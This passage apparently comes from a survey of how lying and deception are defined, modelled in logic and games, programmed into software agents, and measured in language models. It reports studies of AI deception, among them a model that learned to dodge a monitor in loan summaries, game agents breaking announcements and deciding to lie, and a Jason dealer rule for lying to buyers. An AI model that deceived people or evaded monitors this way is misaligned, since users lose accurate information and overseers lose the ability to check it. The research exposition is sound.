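Suppose the tourist does not know whether the museum is open but knows that the tout does. Two worlds are enough to model this, and *w* is the actual one.

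| World | p | B_a | B_b before the lie | B_b after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | false | w | w and v | v |
| v | true | v | w and v | v |

1. At *w* the tout believes ¬*p*, so if he announces *p*, he is lying.
2. He believes *p* at *v* but not at *w*. The tourist therefore loses her arrows to *w*.
3. Her only remaining arrow from *w* leads to *v*, where the museum is open and the tout believes that it is. So she now believes *p*, and believes that he believes it.
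4. His own arrow still leads from *w* to *w*. He believes that the museum is closed and that she thinks it is open.

The formula [¡_a *p*]B_b *p* expresses the result, where [¡_a *p*] means "after *a* lies that *p*". A general axiom connects what the hearer believes after a lie to what she would expect after a truthful announcement, [!_a *p*]:

[¡_a φ]B_b ψ ↔ (B_a ¬φ → B_b [!_a φ]ψ)

If *a* believes that φ is false, then *b* believes ψ after the lie exactly when she believed beforehand that ψ would be true after a truthful announcement of φ. The corresponding axiom for the speaker has [¡_a φ] on both sides, since he knows he is lying.

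In the simpler logic of van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues, the liar can be an observer outside the model, and a lie is just a false announcement. If we represent the tout's lie as such an observer falsely announcing that the tout believes *p*, everyone in the model accepts the announcement, including the tout. He loses his only arrow from *w*, which leaves no worlds that he considers possible there, so he believes everything.

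This logic can describe a lie that adds a false belief: ¬*p* ∧ B_a ¬*p* ∧ ¬B_b *p* ∧ [¡_a *p*]B_b *p*. The museum is closed, the tout believes it is closed, and the tourist does not believe it is open but will after the tout lies. The formula excludes the tourist with the guidebook, because she already believes *p*. But it also excludes a tourist who would have given up her belief if the tout had not confirmed it. Including her would require comparing what happened with what would have happened if the tout had kept quiet.

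The model also assumes that the hearer trusts the speaker. The logic shows how a lie changes the beliefs of a hearer who accepts it, but doesn't explain why she accepts it.

### When the hearer already believes the opposite

If the tourist has looked up the hours, her only arrow from *w* leads back to *w*. The lie deletes that arrow, so she believes every statement, including that the museum is both open and closed. This violates axiom D, which requires consistent beliefs. Van Ditmarsch therefore considers three kinds of hearer.

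Credulous hearers accept every announcement, even if their beliefs become inconsistent. Sceptical hearers reject an announcement that contradicts what they believe. Revising hearers accept it and give up whatever conflicts with it. Models of revising hearers order worlds by plausibility, and people believe what is true in the most plausible worlds. When the tout says that the museum is open, a revising tourist ranks the worlds where he is telling the truth above the others but does not rule the others out. In van Ditmarsch's model, she also finds it more plausible that he is bluffing than that he is lying.

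He illustrates extreme trust with the film *The Invention of Lying*, in which nobody has ever lied. The hero, who has $300 in his account, tells a bank clerk that he has $800. Her screen shows $300, but she assumes the computer is wrong and pays him.

The three kinds of hearer also differ in whether they can recover from a lie. Suppose the tout tells a tourist with no opinion either way that the museum is open, and then a guard tells the tourist that it is closed.

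| Situation | Credulous | Sceptical | Revising |
|---|---|---|---|
| No view, then the lie | open | open | open |
| Believes it is closed, then the lie | everything | closed | open |
| No view, then the lie, then the truth | everything | open | closed |

A hearer who is sceptical in this way keeps whatever she believed first. This protects a tourist who has already looked up the hours, but one who has not will believe the lie and then reject any correction. The tourist who revises her beliefs is easier to fool, but she is the only one of the three who can both believe the lie and later learn the truth.

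### A lie that becomes true

Announcements can also be about what people believe or know, and a lie of this kind can change whether the announcement itself is true. Van Ditmarsch works through an example based on an old riddle. Anne is privately told the number 2 and Bill the number 3. Both know that their numbers are non-negative integers that differ by one.

1. Anne says truthfully, "I do not know your number." With a 2, she thinks Bill has 1 or 3. Her remark shows that she does not have 0, because then she would have known that he had 1. Bill can already tell this from his 3, but it would be news to him if he had 1.
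2. Bill says, "I know your number." He is lying, since with a 3 he cannot tell whether she has 2 or 4.
3. Anne believes him. If he had 3, he would not know her number. If he had 1, he would know after her first remark that she had 2 and not 0. She concludes that he has 1 and says, "I know your number." She is sincere but wrong.
4. Bill can now work out her number. If she had 4, she would think that he had 3 or 5, and with neither could he have known her number. She would have realised that he was lying. So she has 2.

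Bill now knows Anne's number, and the sentence he used to lie has become true. Anne's belief that he knows her number was false when she formed it and is now correct. But she still thinks he has 1, so he has deceived her about his own number, which he never mentioned.

A hearer can also learn from an unsuccessful lie. Suppose that Anne opens with the lie "I know your number." Only someone with 0 could know this at the start, and Bill has 3, so he knows that Anne does not have 0. If he is sceptical, the announcement itself does not change his beliefs about the numbers, but the fact that she lied can. If Anne had 4, she would have known that he could not believe her. If she had 2, she could hope that he had 1 and might believe her. Her lie therefore gives him some reason to think that she has 2.

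In *True Lies*, Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang (2016) study sentences that become true whenever someone announces them falsely. They leave the speaker out of the model and call any false announcement a lie, so a true lie is a sentence φ for which ¬φ → [φ]φ always holds, where [φ] means "after the announcement of φ". One example is *p* ∨ B_b *p*. Suppose the museum is closed, the tourist is undecided, and someone tells her, "Either the museum is open or you believe that it is." The sentence is false when she hears it, but it becomes true because it leads her to believe that the museum is open.

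1. The sentence is false, since the museum is closed and she doesn't believe that it is open.
2. She knows her own mind, so in every world she considers possible, she does not believe that it is open. In these worlds, the sentence can be true only if the museum is open.
3. When she accepts the sentence, she therefore rules out all the worlds where the museum is closed.
4. She now believes that it is open, which makes the second half of the sentence true, and so the whole sentence.

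The museum is still closed, so a sentence that is now true has given her a false belief about it. This works only if she considered it possible that the museum was open. The shorter sentence "You believe that the museum is open" is also a true lie, but for an uninteresting reason. An undecided tourist is sure that this sentence is false, so accepting it removes all her arrows. She then believes everything, including that the museum is open.

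Lies can also become true by changing what people do. In another example from Ågotnes and colleagues, two friends are unsure whether to go to a party, and someone falsely tells each of them that the other is going. Each believes this and decides to go as a result, so both false beliefs become true.

In a Chinese story, the strategist Sun Bin had "Pang Juan dies under this tree" carved at the site of an ambush. His rival, the general Pang Juan, lit a torch to read the words, the light gave him away, and he died there. The carving came true, but Ågotnes and colleagues deny that this fits their definition. Pang Juan would have lit the torch and died whatever the carving said, even if the marks had been natural cracks in the bark.

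### Degrees of belief

Van Ditmarsch's hearers believe a lie completely or not at all. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses probabilities to model a listener, such as a buyer who hears a seller describe a house. The buyer multiplies her probability for each possible state of the house by how likely the seller would be to make the claim in that state, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Abdulhai and colleagues assume she is naive, meaning she thinks any claim the seller makes is true with a fixed high probability.

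Suppose this probability is 90%, and she starts out 50% sure that the house is quiet. When the seller says that it is, her confidence becomes

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

Other buyers respond differently to the same claim.

| Buyer's view of the seller | Chance of the claim if quiet | Chance if noisy | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% reliable | 90% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
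| 90% reliable, but she has heard traffic | 90% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Praises a noisy house half the time | 100% | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| Always praises the house | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The second buyer neither rejects the claim nor adopts it, so she falls between the sceptical and the revising hearer. The last buyer learns nothing, because she would have heard the same words whether or not the house was noisy. If it is noisy, the seller is lying to all four buyers, but he does not change what the last one believes.

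Silence can also mislead a buyer. The naive buyer ignores features that the seller does not mention. But suppose another buyer thinks the seller would be 90% likely to tell her about damp if the house were damp, and would never mention it if the house were dry. If she is initially 50% sure that the house is damp and he says nothing, her confidence falls to (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5), or about 9%. If the house is damp, his silence has misled her about as much as a false claim would mislead the naive buyer.

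Abdulhai and colleagues measure deception by "belief misalignment", the distance between the listener's beliefs and the truth. If the house is noisy, the seller's claim that it is quiet raises the naive buyer's distance from the truth from 0.5 to 0.9. If it is quiet, the same claim reduces the distance to 0.1. An earlier measure, deceptive regret, counts only how far her beliefs move, which is 0.4 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish misleading her from informing her. But a large distance alone doesn't show that the seller is to blame. A buyer who was already 90% sure that the noisy house was quiet would have the same misalignment if he said nothing about noise. O'Neill's formula has the same problem. Comparing the buyer's beliefs before and after the seller speaks solves only part of it, because he might also have kept her from finding out about the noise.

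### Lying and deceiving in games

The buyer who expects constant praise resembles a player of Liar's Dice, a game in which players make claims about dice that the others cannot see. All players know the rules allow false claims, so van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues conclude that lying in such games does not create false beliefs.

A hearer who knows the speaker's strategy can still be misled if the speaker's claims have some connection to the truth. Suppose a card player has a strong hand half the time. He always claims to have one when he does, and also claims it one time in three when he does not. An opponent who knows this strategy will still raise her confidence that he has a strong hand from 50% to 75% when she hears the claim. Her confidence is justified, since three quarters of his claims are true. But when he bluffs, he moves her further from the truth.

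The economist Joel Sobel distinguishes lying from deception in games. Whether a message is a lie depends on its accepted meaning, regardless of how anyone responds, but whether it is deceptive depends on how the audience interprets it. On this view, a speaker can lie without deceiving anyone or deceive without lying.

Brian Skyrms's account of signals doesn't depend on accepted meanings or intentions, so it can apply to animals as well as people. For Skyrms, a signal carries misinformation if it makes the true state of affairs less probable for the receiver or makes a false one more probable. It is deceptive if it also benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. Don Fallis and Peter Lewis object that this definition counts too many signals as misinformation. Suppose the museum closes every Monday, but the tourist thinks the closing day is equally likely to be Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday.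 If a clerk tells her that it is not Wednesday, her confidence in Tuesday rises from 33% to 50%, which makes the signal misinformation by Skyrms's definition, even though her confidence in Monday rises just as much. Fallis and Lewis propose judging a signal by the accuracy of the receiver's beliefs as a whole. On one measure, the sum of the squared distances from the truth for the three days, her inaccuracy falls from 0.67 to 0.5, so the clerk has informed her.

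Both accounts compare the receiver's beliefs before and after the signal. In the war game from the experiments on AI deception, a signaller who always defends leaves the target 90% sure that it faces a strong opponent, just as it was before the signal. By this comparison, a weak signaller who defends has not misinformed the target, but by the definition in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* it has deceived the target, who would have attacked if the signaller had honestly retreated. Similarly, the seller who always praises his house does not change the buyer's mind, but she would probably have believed him if he had admitted that the house was noisy.

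## Applying the definitions to software agents and language models

Agent-oriented programming languages store a software agent's beliefs, including its beliefs about other agents, as a list of sentences. A programmer can read this list to check whether the agent meets a definition of lying, whereas nobody can directly check whether the tout believes the museum is closed. Language models have no such list, and researchers disagree about what to measure instead.

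### A car dealer in Jason

In Jason, a programming language for software agents, an agent that believes a certain BMW is unsafe might have ¬safe(bmw) in its belief base. Jason also labels the beliefs an agent receives with their source. If a buyer's belief base contains safe(bmw)[source(dealer)], the buyer believes the car is safe because the dealer said so. O'Neill's formula for deception leaves out the source of a belief, so it does not distinguish a tourist who trusts the tout from one who trusts her guidebook.

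*Lies, Bullshit, and Deception in Agent-Oriented Programming Languages* (Panisson, Sarkadi and colleagues, 2018) uses Jason to program an agent that can lie, bullshit and deceive, with a car sale as the example. The agent is completely certain of its beliefs about others. *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) adds uncertainty and a way for the dealer to simulate the buyer's reasoning.

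In the 2019 version, the dealer believes that the BMW is unsafe and wants the buyer to conclude that he should buy it. One rule makes the dealer answer that the car is safe if five conditions hold:

1. The dealer's inbox contains a message from the buyer asking whether safe(bmw) is true.
2. The dealer believes that the buyer would infer buy(bmw) from safe(bmw).
3. The dealer believes that the buyer believes neither safe(bmw) nor ¬safe(bmw).
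4. If the dealer adds "the buyer believes safe(bmw)" to its model of the buyer, "the buyer believes buy(bmw)" follows.
5. A function called Conf() returns "true", which means that the dealer rates its chance of success highly enough.

The program then deletes the question from the inbox and puts the answer, safe(bmw), in the outbox. If only the fifth condition fails, a second rule makes the dealer answer truthfully, which includes admitting ignorance if it has no belief about the car's safety.

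A lack of information about the buyer is not enough to meet the third condition, because a dealer that has never considered what the buyer believes does not count him as ignorant. In FIDE, by contrast, an empty model of the buyer would mean that he shared the dealer's beliefs.

None of the five conditions concerns what the dealer itself believes about the car, so the same rule can produce several of the acts that BIC distinguishes.

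| What the dealer believes | What the answer "it is safe" is in BIC |
|---|---|
| The car is unsafe | a lie |
| Nothing either way about its safety | bullshit |
| The car is safe, but the buyer should not buy it | a half-truth |
| The car is safe, and the buyer should buy it | sincere communication |

Sarkadi and colleagues define deception as the intention to make another agent believe something that the deceiver believes is false, to achieve an ulterior goal. The rule applies to the last row even though that row does not fit this definition. The rule also doesn't check that the dealer wants the buyer to conclude buy(bmw), although the accompanying explanation includes this condition. Programming deception as they define it would require adding both conditions.

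### Estimating the chance of success

The dealer estimates its chance of success by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1: the buyer's trust in the dealer, the dealer's skill at reading that trust, and the dealer's confidence in its model of the buyer. If all three are 0.8, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51. A reckless dealer tries to deceive if the estimate is at least 0.25, and a cautious one only if it is at least 0.75. Similarly, a credulous buyer believes the dealer if his trust is at least 0.25, and a sceptical one only if it is at least 0.75. A buyer whose trust is below his threshold believes the opposite of what the dealer says.

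Suppose trust is only 0.4 and the other two numbers are still 0.8, so the estimate is about 0.26. The BMW is unsafe.

| Dealer | Buyer | The dealer says | The buyer believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Credulous | unsafe | unsafe |
| Cautious | Sceptical | unsafe | safe |
| Reckless | Credulous | safe | safe |
| Reckless | Sceptical | safe | unsafe |

The sceptical buyer forms a false belief when the dealer is honest and learns the truth when the dealer lies. Sarkadi and colleagues call the second row unintended deception, and conclude that scepticism can help deceivers reach their goals without trying. By their own definition, though, this case is not deception, because the dealer did not intend to mislead the buyer. A dealer who told the truth because it expected disbelief would be deceiving the buyer, like Pavel in the joke about Pinsk. But Sarkadi and colleagues say their agents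 would need a deeper model of other minds to plan this.

The result depends on what distrust means in the model. Believing the opposite of what someone says makes sense only if he is wrong more often than right. A buyer who thinks the dealer would call any car safe should keep the view he already had. If the sceptical buyer did this, he would remain ignorant in both of his rows and nobody would mislead him.

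Multiplying the three numbers also has odd effects. A dealer with little skill always underestimates the buyer's trust, though one would expect it to guess too high about as often as too low. A cautious dealer's lies never fail, because it lies only if its estimate is at least 0.75. The buyer's trust is never lower than that estimate, so even a sceptical buyer believes the lie.

### Populations of deceivers

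*The Triangles of Dishonesty* (Sarkadi and Lewis, 2024) modelled how lies, bullshit and deception evolve in societies of agents. According to *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (Song, Sarkadi and Han, 2026), the earlier study found that deception becomes evolutionarily stable only when agents care about doing better than others, and not when they care solely about their own payoffs.

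Song and colleagues build on the competitive version of this model, which has three strategies. Deceivers try to give others false beliefs, truth-tellers are honest and check nothing, and investigators are honest and pay to check what others say. Whatever one agent gains from a meeting, the other loses. With Sarkadi and Lewis's usual settings, and *c* for the cost of deceiving, the payoffs are:

- A deceiver who meets a truth-teller gains 0.5 − *c*.
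- A truth-teller who meets an investigator gains 0.25, because only the investigator pays for checking.
- A deceiver who meets an investigator gains 0.25 − *c*.

If *c* is below 0.25, deceivers beat both truth-tellers and investigators, and if it is above 0.5, they lose to both. In between, deceivers beat truth-tellers, truth-tellers beat investigators, and investigators beat deceivers. Song and colleagues simulated 900 agents that tend to copy more successful neighbours. When *c* was 0.4, the population kept cycling through the three strategies.

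A penalty for exposed deceivers did not end the cycles or stabilise truth-telling. The payoff formula helps to explain this, because it multiplies the result of a meeting between a deceiver and an investigator by one minus the penalty. When the result is a loss for the deceiver, the penalty therefore reduces that loss. For example, when *c* is 0.4, the deceiver loses 0.15 without a penalty but only 0.03 with a penalty of 0.8.

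Song and colleagues also added AI agents that never change strategy. The table shows how many of them had the largest effect on the other agents. In the scale-free network, a few agents have many connections and most have few.

| Network | Permanent truth-tellers | Deceivers among the rest | Permanent investigators | Truth-tellers among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square grid | 13% | 85.1% | 29% | 66.0% |
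| Everyone connected | 30% | 70.0% | 20% | 80.0% |
| Scale-free | 2% | 88.8% | 1% | 74.1% |

Permanent truth-tellers increased deception because they gave deceivers victims who never learned. Permanent investigators made deception unprofitable, and truth-tellers benefited without having to investigate. Both effects peaked and then weakened as more permanent agents were added, although the scale-free network had a second, smaller peak at about 30%.

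The deceivers in this version may say anything, whether true, false or in between, as long as it misleads, so the simulations cannot show whether liars or bullshitters would do better.

### Beliefs and goals in a language model

No part of a language model is known to work like Jason's belief base. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this makes it hard even to collect clear examples of deception. They want to detect strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. To test a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues think researchers do not yet have them.

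One difficulty is distinguishing strategy from reflex. A stick insect misleads birds by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have a theory about what its owner will think, or may have learned that whining gets the door opened. One test is whether the dog gives up when its owner is obviously sceptical. Researchers have trained a language model to give wrong answers to any user named Alice, but the model probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

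Other cases are less clear. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decided on the loans. The training rewarded bias against certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from those countries more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have planned to hide its reasons or just acquired a habit of harsh wording. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely in such a narrow task, but say that only further investigation could settle the question.

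Role-play also makes the definitions hard to apply. Chatbots have usually been reluctant to deceive, so experimenters often put them in fictional situations that encourage it. A model that says something false there may be trying to mislead someone or following an instruction to play a dishonest character. A model playing a character resembles an actor on stage, who is not lying. But whether role-play is innocent also depends on the audience. If a company tells a chatbot to play a salesman who never admits faults, customers who cannot see this instruction may be deceived, even if the chatbot treats the conversation as fiction.

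Finally, a prompt can change what a model believes. Suppose a chatbot says a museum is closed on Mondays. Someone then adds a leaflet announcing new hours to the prompt, and the chatbot says the museum is open on Mondays. The two answers conflict, but the chatbot may be honest both times. Smith and colleagues show that some prompts that seem to make models lie may instead change what the models believe.

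They suggest testing a model in closely related situations to see whether its behaviour changes with what it believes. This is the experiment with the sceptical dog owner, and it resembles Ward and colleagues' test of what an agent does when an outcome is guaranteed.

### Comparing what a model says with what it believes

The MASK benchmark, which Richard Ren and colleagues published in 2025, measures lying but not the intention to deceive. It first asks a model neutral questions to find out what it believes, then pressures it to say something else. A statement that contradicts the model's belief counts as a lie. In BIC's terms, such a lie is C_ab *p* ∧ B_a ¬*p*, which is Caminada's definition with a hearer added.

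This still requires knowing what the model believes, but not what it is trying to achieve. The neutral answer is evidence about the answer under pressure only if the model's belief stayed the same between the two. Smith and colleagues discuss an example from MASK in connection with role-play, and are not sure that its labels identify strategic deception. They also point out that other researchers have used MASK to test for deception, although Ren's group presented it mainly as a measure of a model's tendency to lie.

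DeceptionBench, also from 2025, likewise compares a model's answers to neutral prompts with its answers under other prompts. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) object that such comparisons assume the neutral answer is honest. If a model deceives even when the prompt gives it no reason to, its two answers may agree, and the benchmark will then miss the deception.

Some experiments from 2026 compare what agents say with what they do. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes a game in which agents run by language models announced whether and whom they would attack on their next turn. The agents acted against 44% of their announcements even without permission to lie, and against 65% with permission. Most of the increase came from announcing one target and attacking another, which rose from 17% to 34%. Promising peace and then attacking hardly became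 more common.

The comparison is useful because anyone can see whether an agent did what it announced. But a broken announcement is a lie only if the agent did not mean it at the time. An agent that sincerely planned to attack one neighbour, and then saw a better target, would count as dishonest in this experiment. Excluding such changes of plan would require knowing what the agent intended when it spoke.

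*Evolving Deception* (2026) looks for this intention in agents' written reflections. Agents using Google's Gemini explicitly decided to lie in 80% of turns, and those using the Chinese model Qwen did so in 60%. When the agents' improvement process favoured honesty, the Qwen agents decided to stop deceiving about 90% of the time. Agents using Kimi, another Chinese model, decided to stop only about 60% of the time and still chose deception about 30% of the time.

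An explicit decision to lie is better evidence of intention than a false statement alone, because it rules out an honest mistake. Smith and colleagues accept written reasoning as a sound basis for labelling current models, but doubt that it will always be enough. A model could mislead people without writing down a plan, and its reflections might also be misleading if it had learned to hide its aims.

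### Defining deception by its effects

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a survey of research on the subject, avoid the question of intention by defining deception through its effects. A system sends a signal to a receiver, who forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive under three conditions:

1. The receiver's action benefits the system, or could do so.
2. The action is a reasonable response to what the receiver believes.
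3. The receiver's belief conflicts with what the system believes, even if the receiver's belief happens to be true.

The definition simplifies some hard cases, such as the loan summaries, because it does not depend on whether the model planned to get past the monitor or had picked up a habit. If the monitor passed the summaries because it mistook them for unbiased ones, and this earned the model a reward, the remaining question is whether the model had a different belief about them.

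The definition does not require a system to have intentions, but its third condition requires it to have beliefs. By this definition, a chatbot without beliefs could never deceive anyone, however many people it misled for its own benefit. The condition could refer to what is true instead of what the system believes, but then honest mistakes could count as deception. If a chatbot trained to increase sales confidently but wrongly told a shopper that a camera was waterproof, its mistake would meet the revised conditions.

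Chen and colleagues separate deception from hallucination partly by saying that a system gains nothing from a hallucination. The camera example suggests that a system can sometimes gain as much from an error as from a lie. In explaining the definition, they also say that deceptive signals induce false beliefs, but the third condition allows true ones. If Sartre's prisoner benefits from the guards going to the cemetery, he deceives them under the condition as written but not under the explanation, because his comrade is there and the guards' belief is true.

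The definition is easiest to apply where the rules fix what counts as a benefit. Weninger (2026) studies AI agents playing *Among Us*, in which an imposter hides among a crew and wins by deceiving them. If the crew vote out one of their own because of what the imposter said, the imposter clearly benefits, and the game determines which player is the imposter. A chatbot giving advice has no score that outsiders can look up, so one must first decide whether its objective is to inform the user, please the user or make money for its developer.

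A functional definition of deception can still involve intention. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023) also call their definition functional in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, but it belongs to a causal approach that keeps an intention condition and defines intention by behaviour.

### Measuring intention as a bias

Wu and colleagues also require intention. They define deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate facts in order to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. They measure "deliberate attempt" and "considers false" separately, using prompts that give the model no reason to deceive.

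The questions are about whether one invented person can contact another. The prompt lists who can contact whom and gives rules. For example, if Ann can contact Ben and Ben can contact Carl, then Ann can contact Carl. Longer lists make the questions harder, and the invented names prevent the model from relying on what it learned in training.

The intention score compares questions of equal difficulty whose correct answers are "yes" and "no":

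ρ = log(probability of correctly saying "yes" / probability of correctly saying "no")

A model with no hidden preference should be equally accurate when the people are connected and when they are not, which gives a score of 0. If a model is right 90% of the time when they are connected but only 45% of the time when they are not, the ratio is 2 and the score is about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), which suggests a preference for finding a connection.

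The model might also be biased toward answering "yes". Wu and colleagues therefore ask each question again in reversed form, which swaps the correct answers, and take the geometric mean of the two ratios. Suppose a bias toward connections doubles the ratio, and a bias toward "yes" doubles it again. The original questions then give a ratio of 4 and the reversed ones a ratio of 1. The geometric mean is √(4 × 1) = 2, which leaves only the bias toward connections.

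The behaviour score is the probability that the model answers a hard question wrongly but, in the same conversation, correctly answers a simpler question about a fact the hard one depends on. Wu and colleagues treat the answer to the simpler question as the model's belief, because psychologists have found that people are more likely to answer truthfully when a question takes little mental effort. They again take the geometric mean of the probabilities for the original and reversed questions, so probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 give a score of √(0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.24.

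Neither score is enough alone, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. They interpret them together:

| | Low behaviour score | High behaviour score |
|---|---|---|
| **Intention score near 0** | truthful | guessing |
| **Intention score far from 0** | hallucinating | deceiving |

They tested 16 leading models. For most of them, both scores rose as the questions became harder. More capable models did not consistently have lower scores.

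A model could also get two high scores without trying to make anyone believe anything. It might detect a missing link when asked about it directly, but skim a long list and answer as if the chain were complete. It would then be biased towards reporting connections and would contradict its own simple answers. Harder questions would make such shortcuts more likely, so both scores would rise together.

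The hotel clerk who overlooked the public holiday made the same kind of mistake, and BIC counts him as a liar because it assumes logical omniscience. The behaviour score rests on a similar assumption, that the model used any fact it can state. The intention score is also limited because it measures a preference for certain answers, not an intention about what a hearer will believe. Testing for such an intention would require changing what the model is told about its audience and seeing whether its answers change.

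### Can a robot lie?

Ordinary speakers may already have a view on whether robots can lie. In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) gave 333 people in the United States a story about Ken, a receptionist at a London hotel. Ken thinks that the manager is in her office and does not want to be disturbed, so he tells a guest that she is not in the hotel. Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was "an advanced robot driven by artificial intelligence". In half of the versions, the manager had gone out without Ken knowing.

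The table shows the percentage who answered "yes" to each question. The figures in the last two rows follow from Kneer's regression results.

| | Human, false statement | Robot, false statement | Human, true statement | Robot, true statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did Ken lie? | 92% | 92% | 75% | 64% |
| Did he intend to deceive the guest? | 83% | 85% | 97% | 78% |
| Did he actually deceive the guest? | 98% | 97% | 16% | 18% |

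When the statement was false, people judged the robot and the human almost identically. When it was accidentally true, most still said that Ken had lied, which supports the traditional definition over the view that a lie must be false. Fewer people said this of the robot, but the difference could be due to chance. The difference in intention, 97% versus 78%, is too large to be due to chance. Participants also blamed the robot about as much as the human, and blamed both less when the statement was true.

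Kneer concludes that the everyday concept of lying applies to artificial agents in the same way as to people, at least in this kind of situation. He argues that what matters in practice is how people see robots, and does not claim that robots have intentions in the strong sense that some philosophical theories require. He also warns that people who blame a robot for lying may blame the humans behind it too little.

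However, the experiment did not require participants to judge whether a machine has beliefs, which is the hardest question. The story states what Ken thinks and that the robot "can take its own decision", so participants only had to judge whether a machine with beliefs can lie. People who talk to a real chatbot have no such account of what it thinks.
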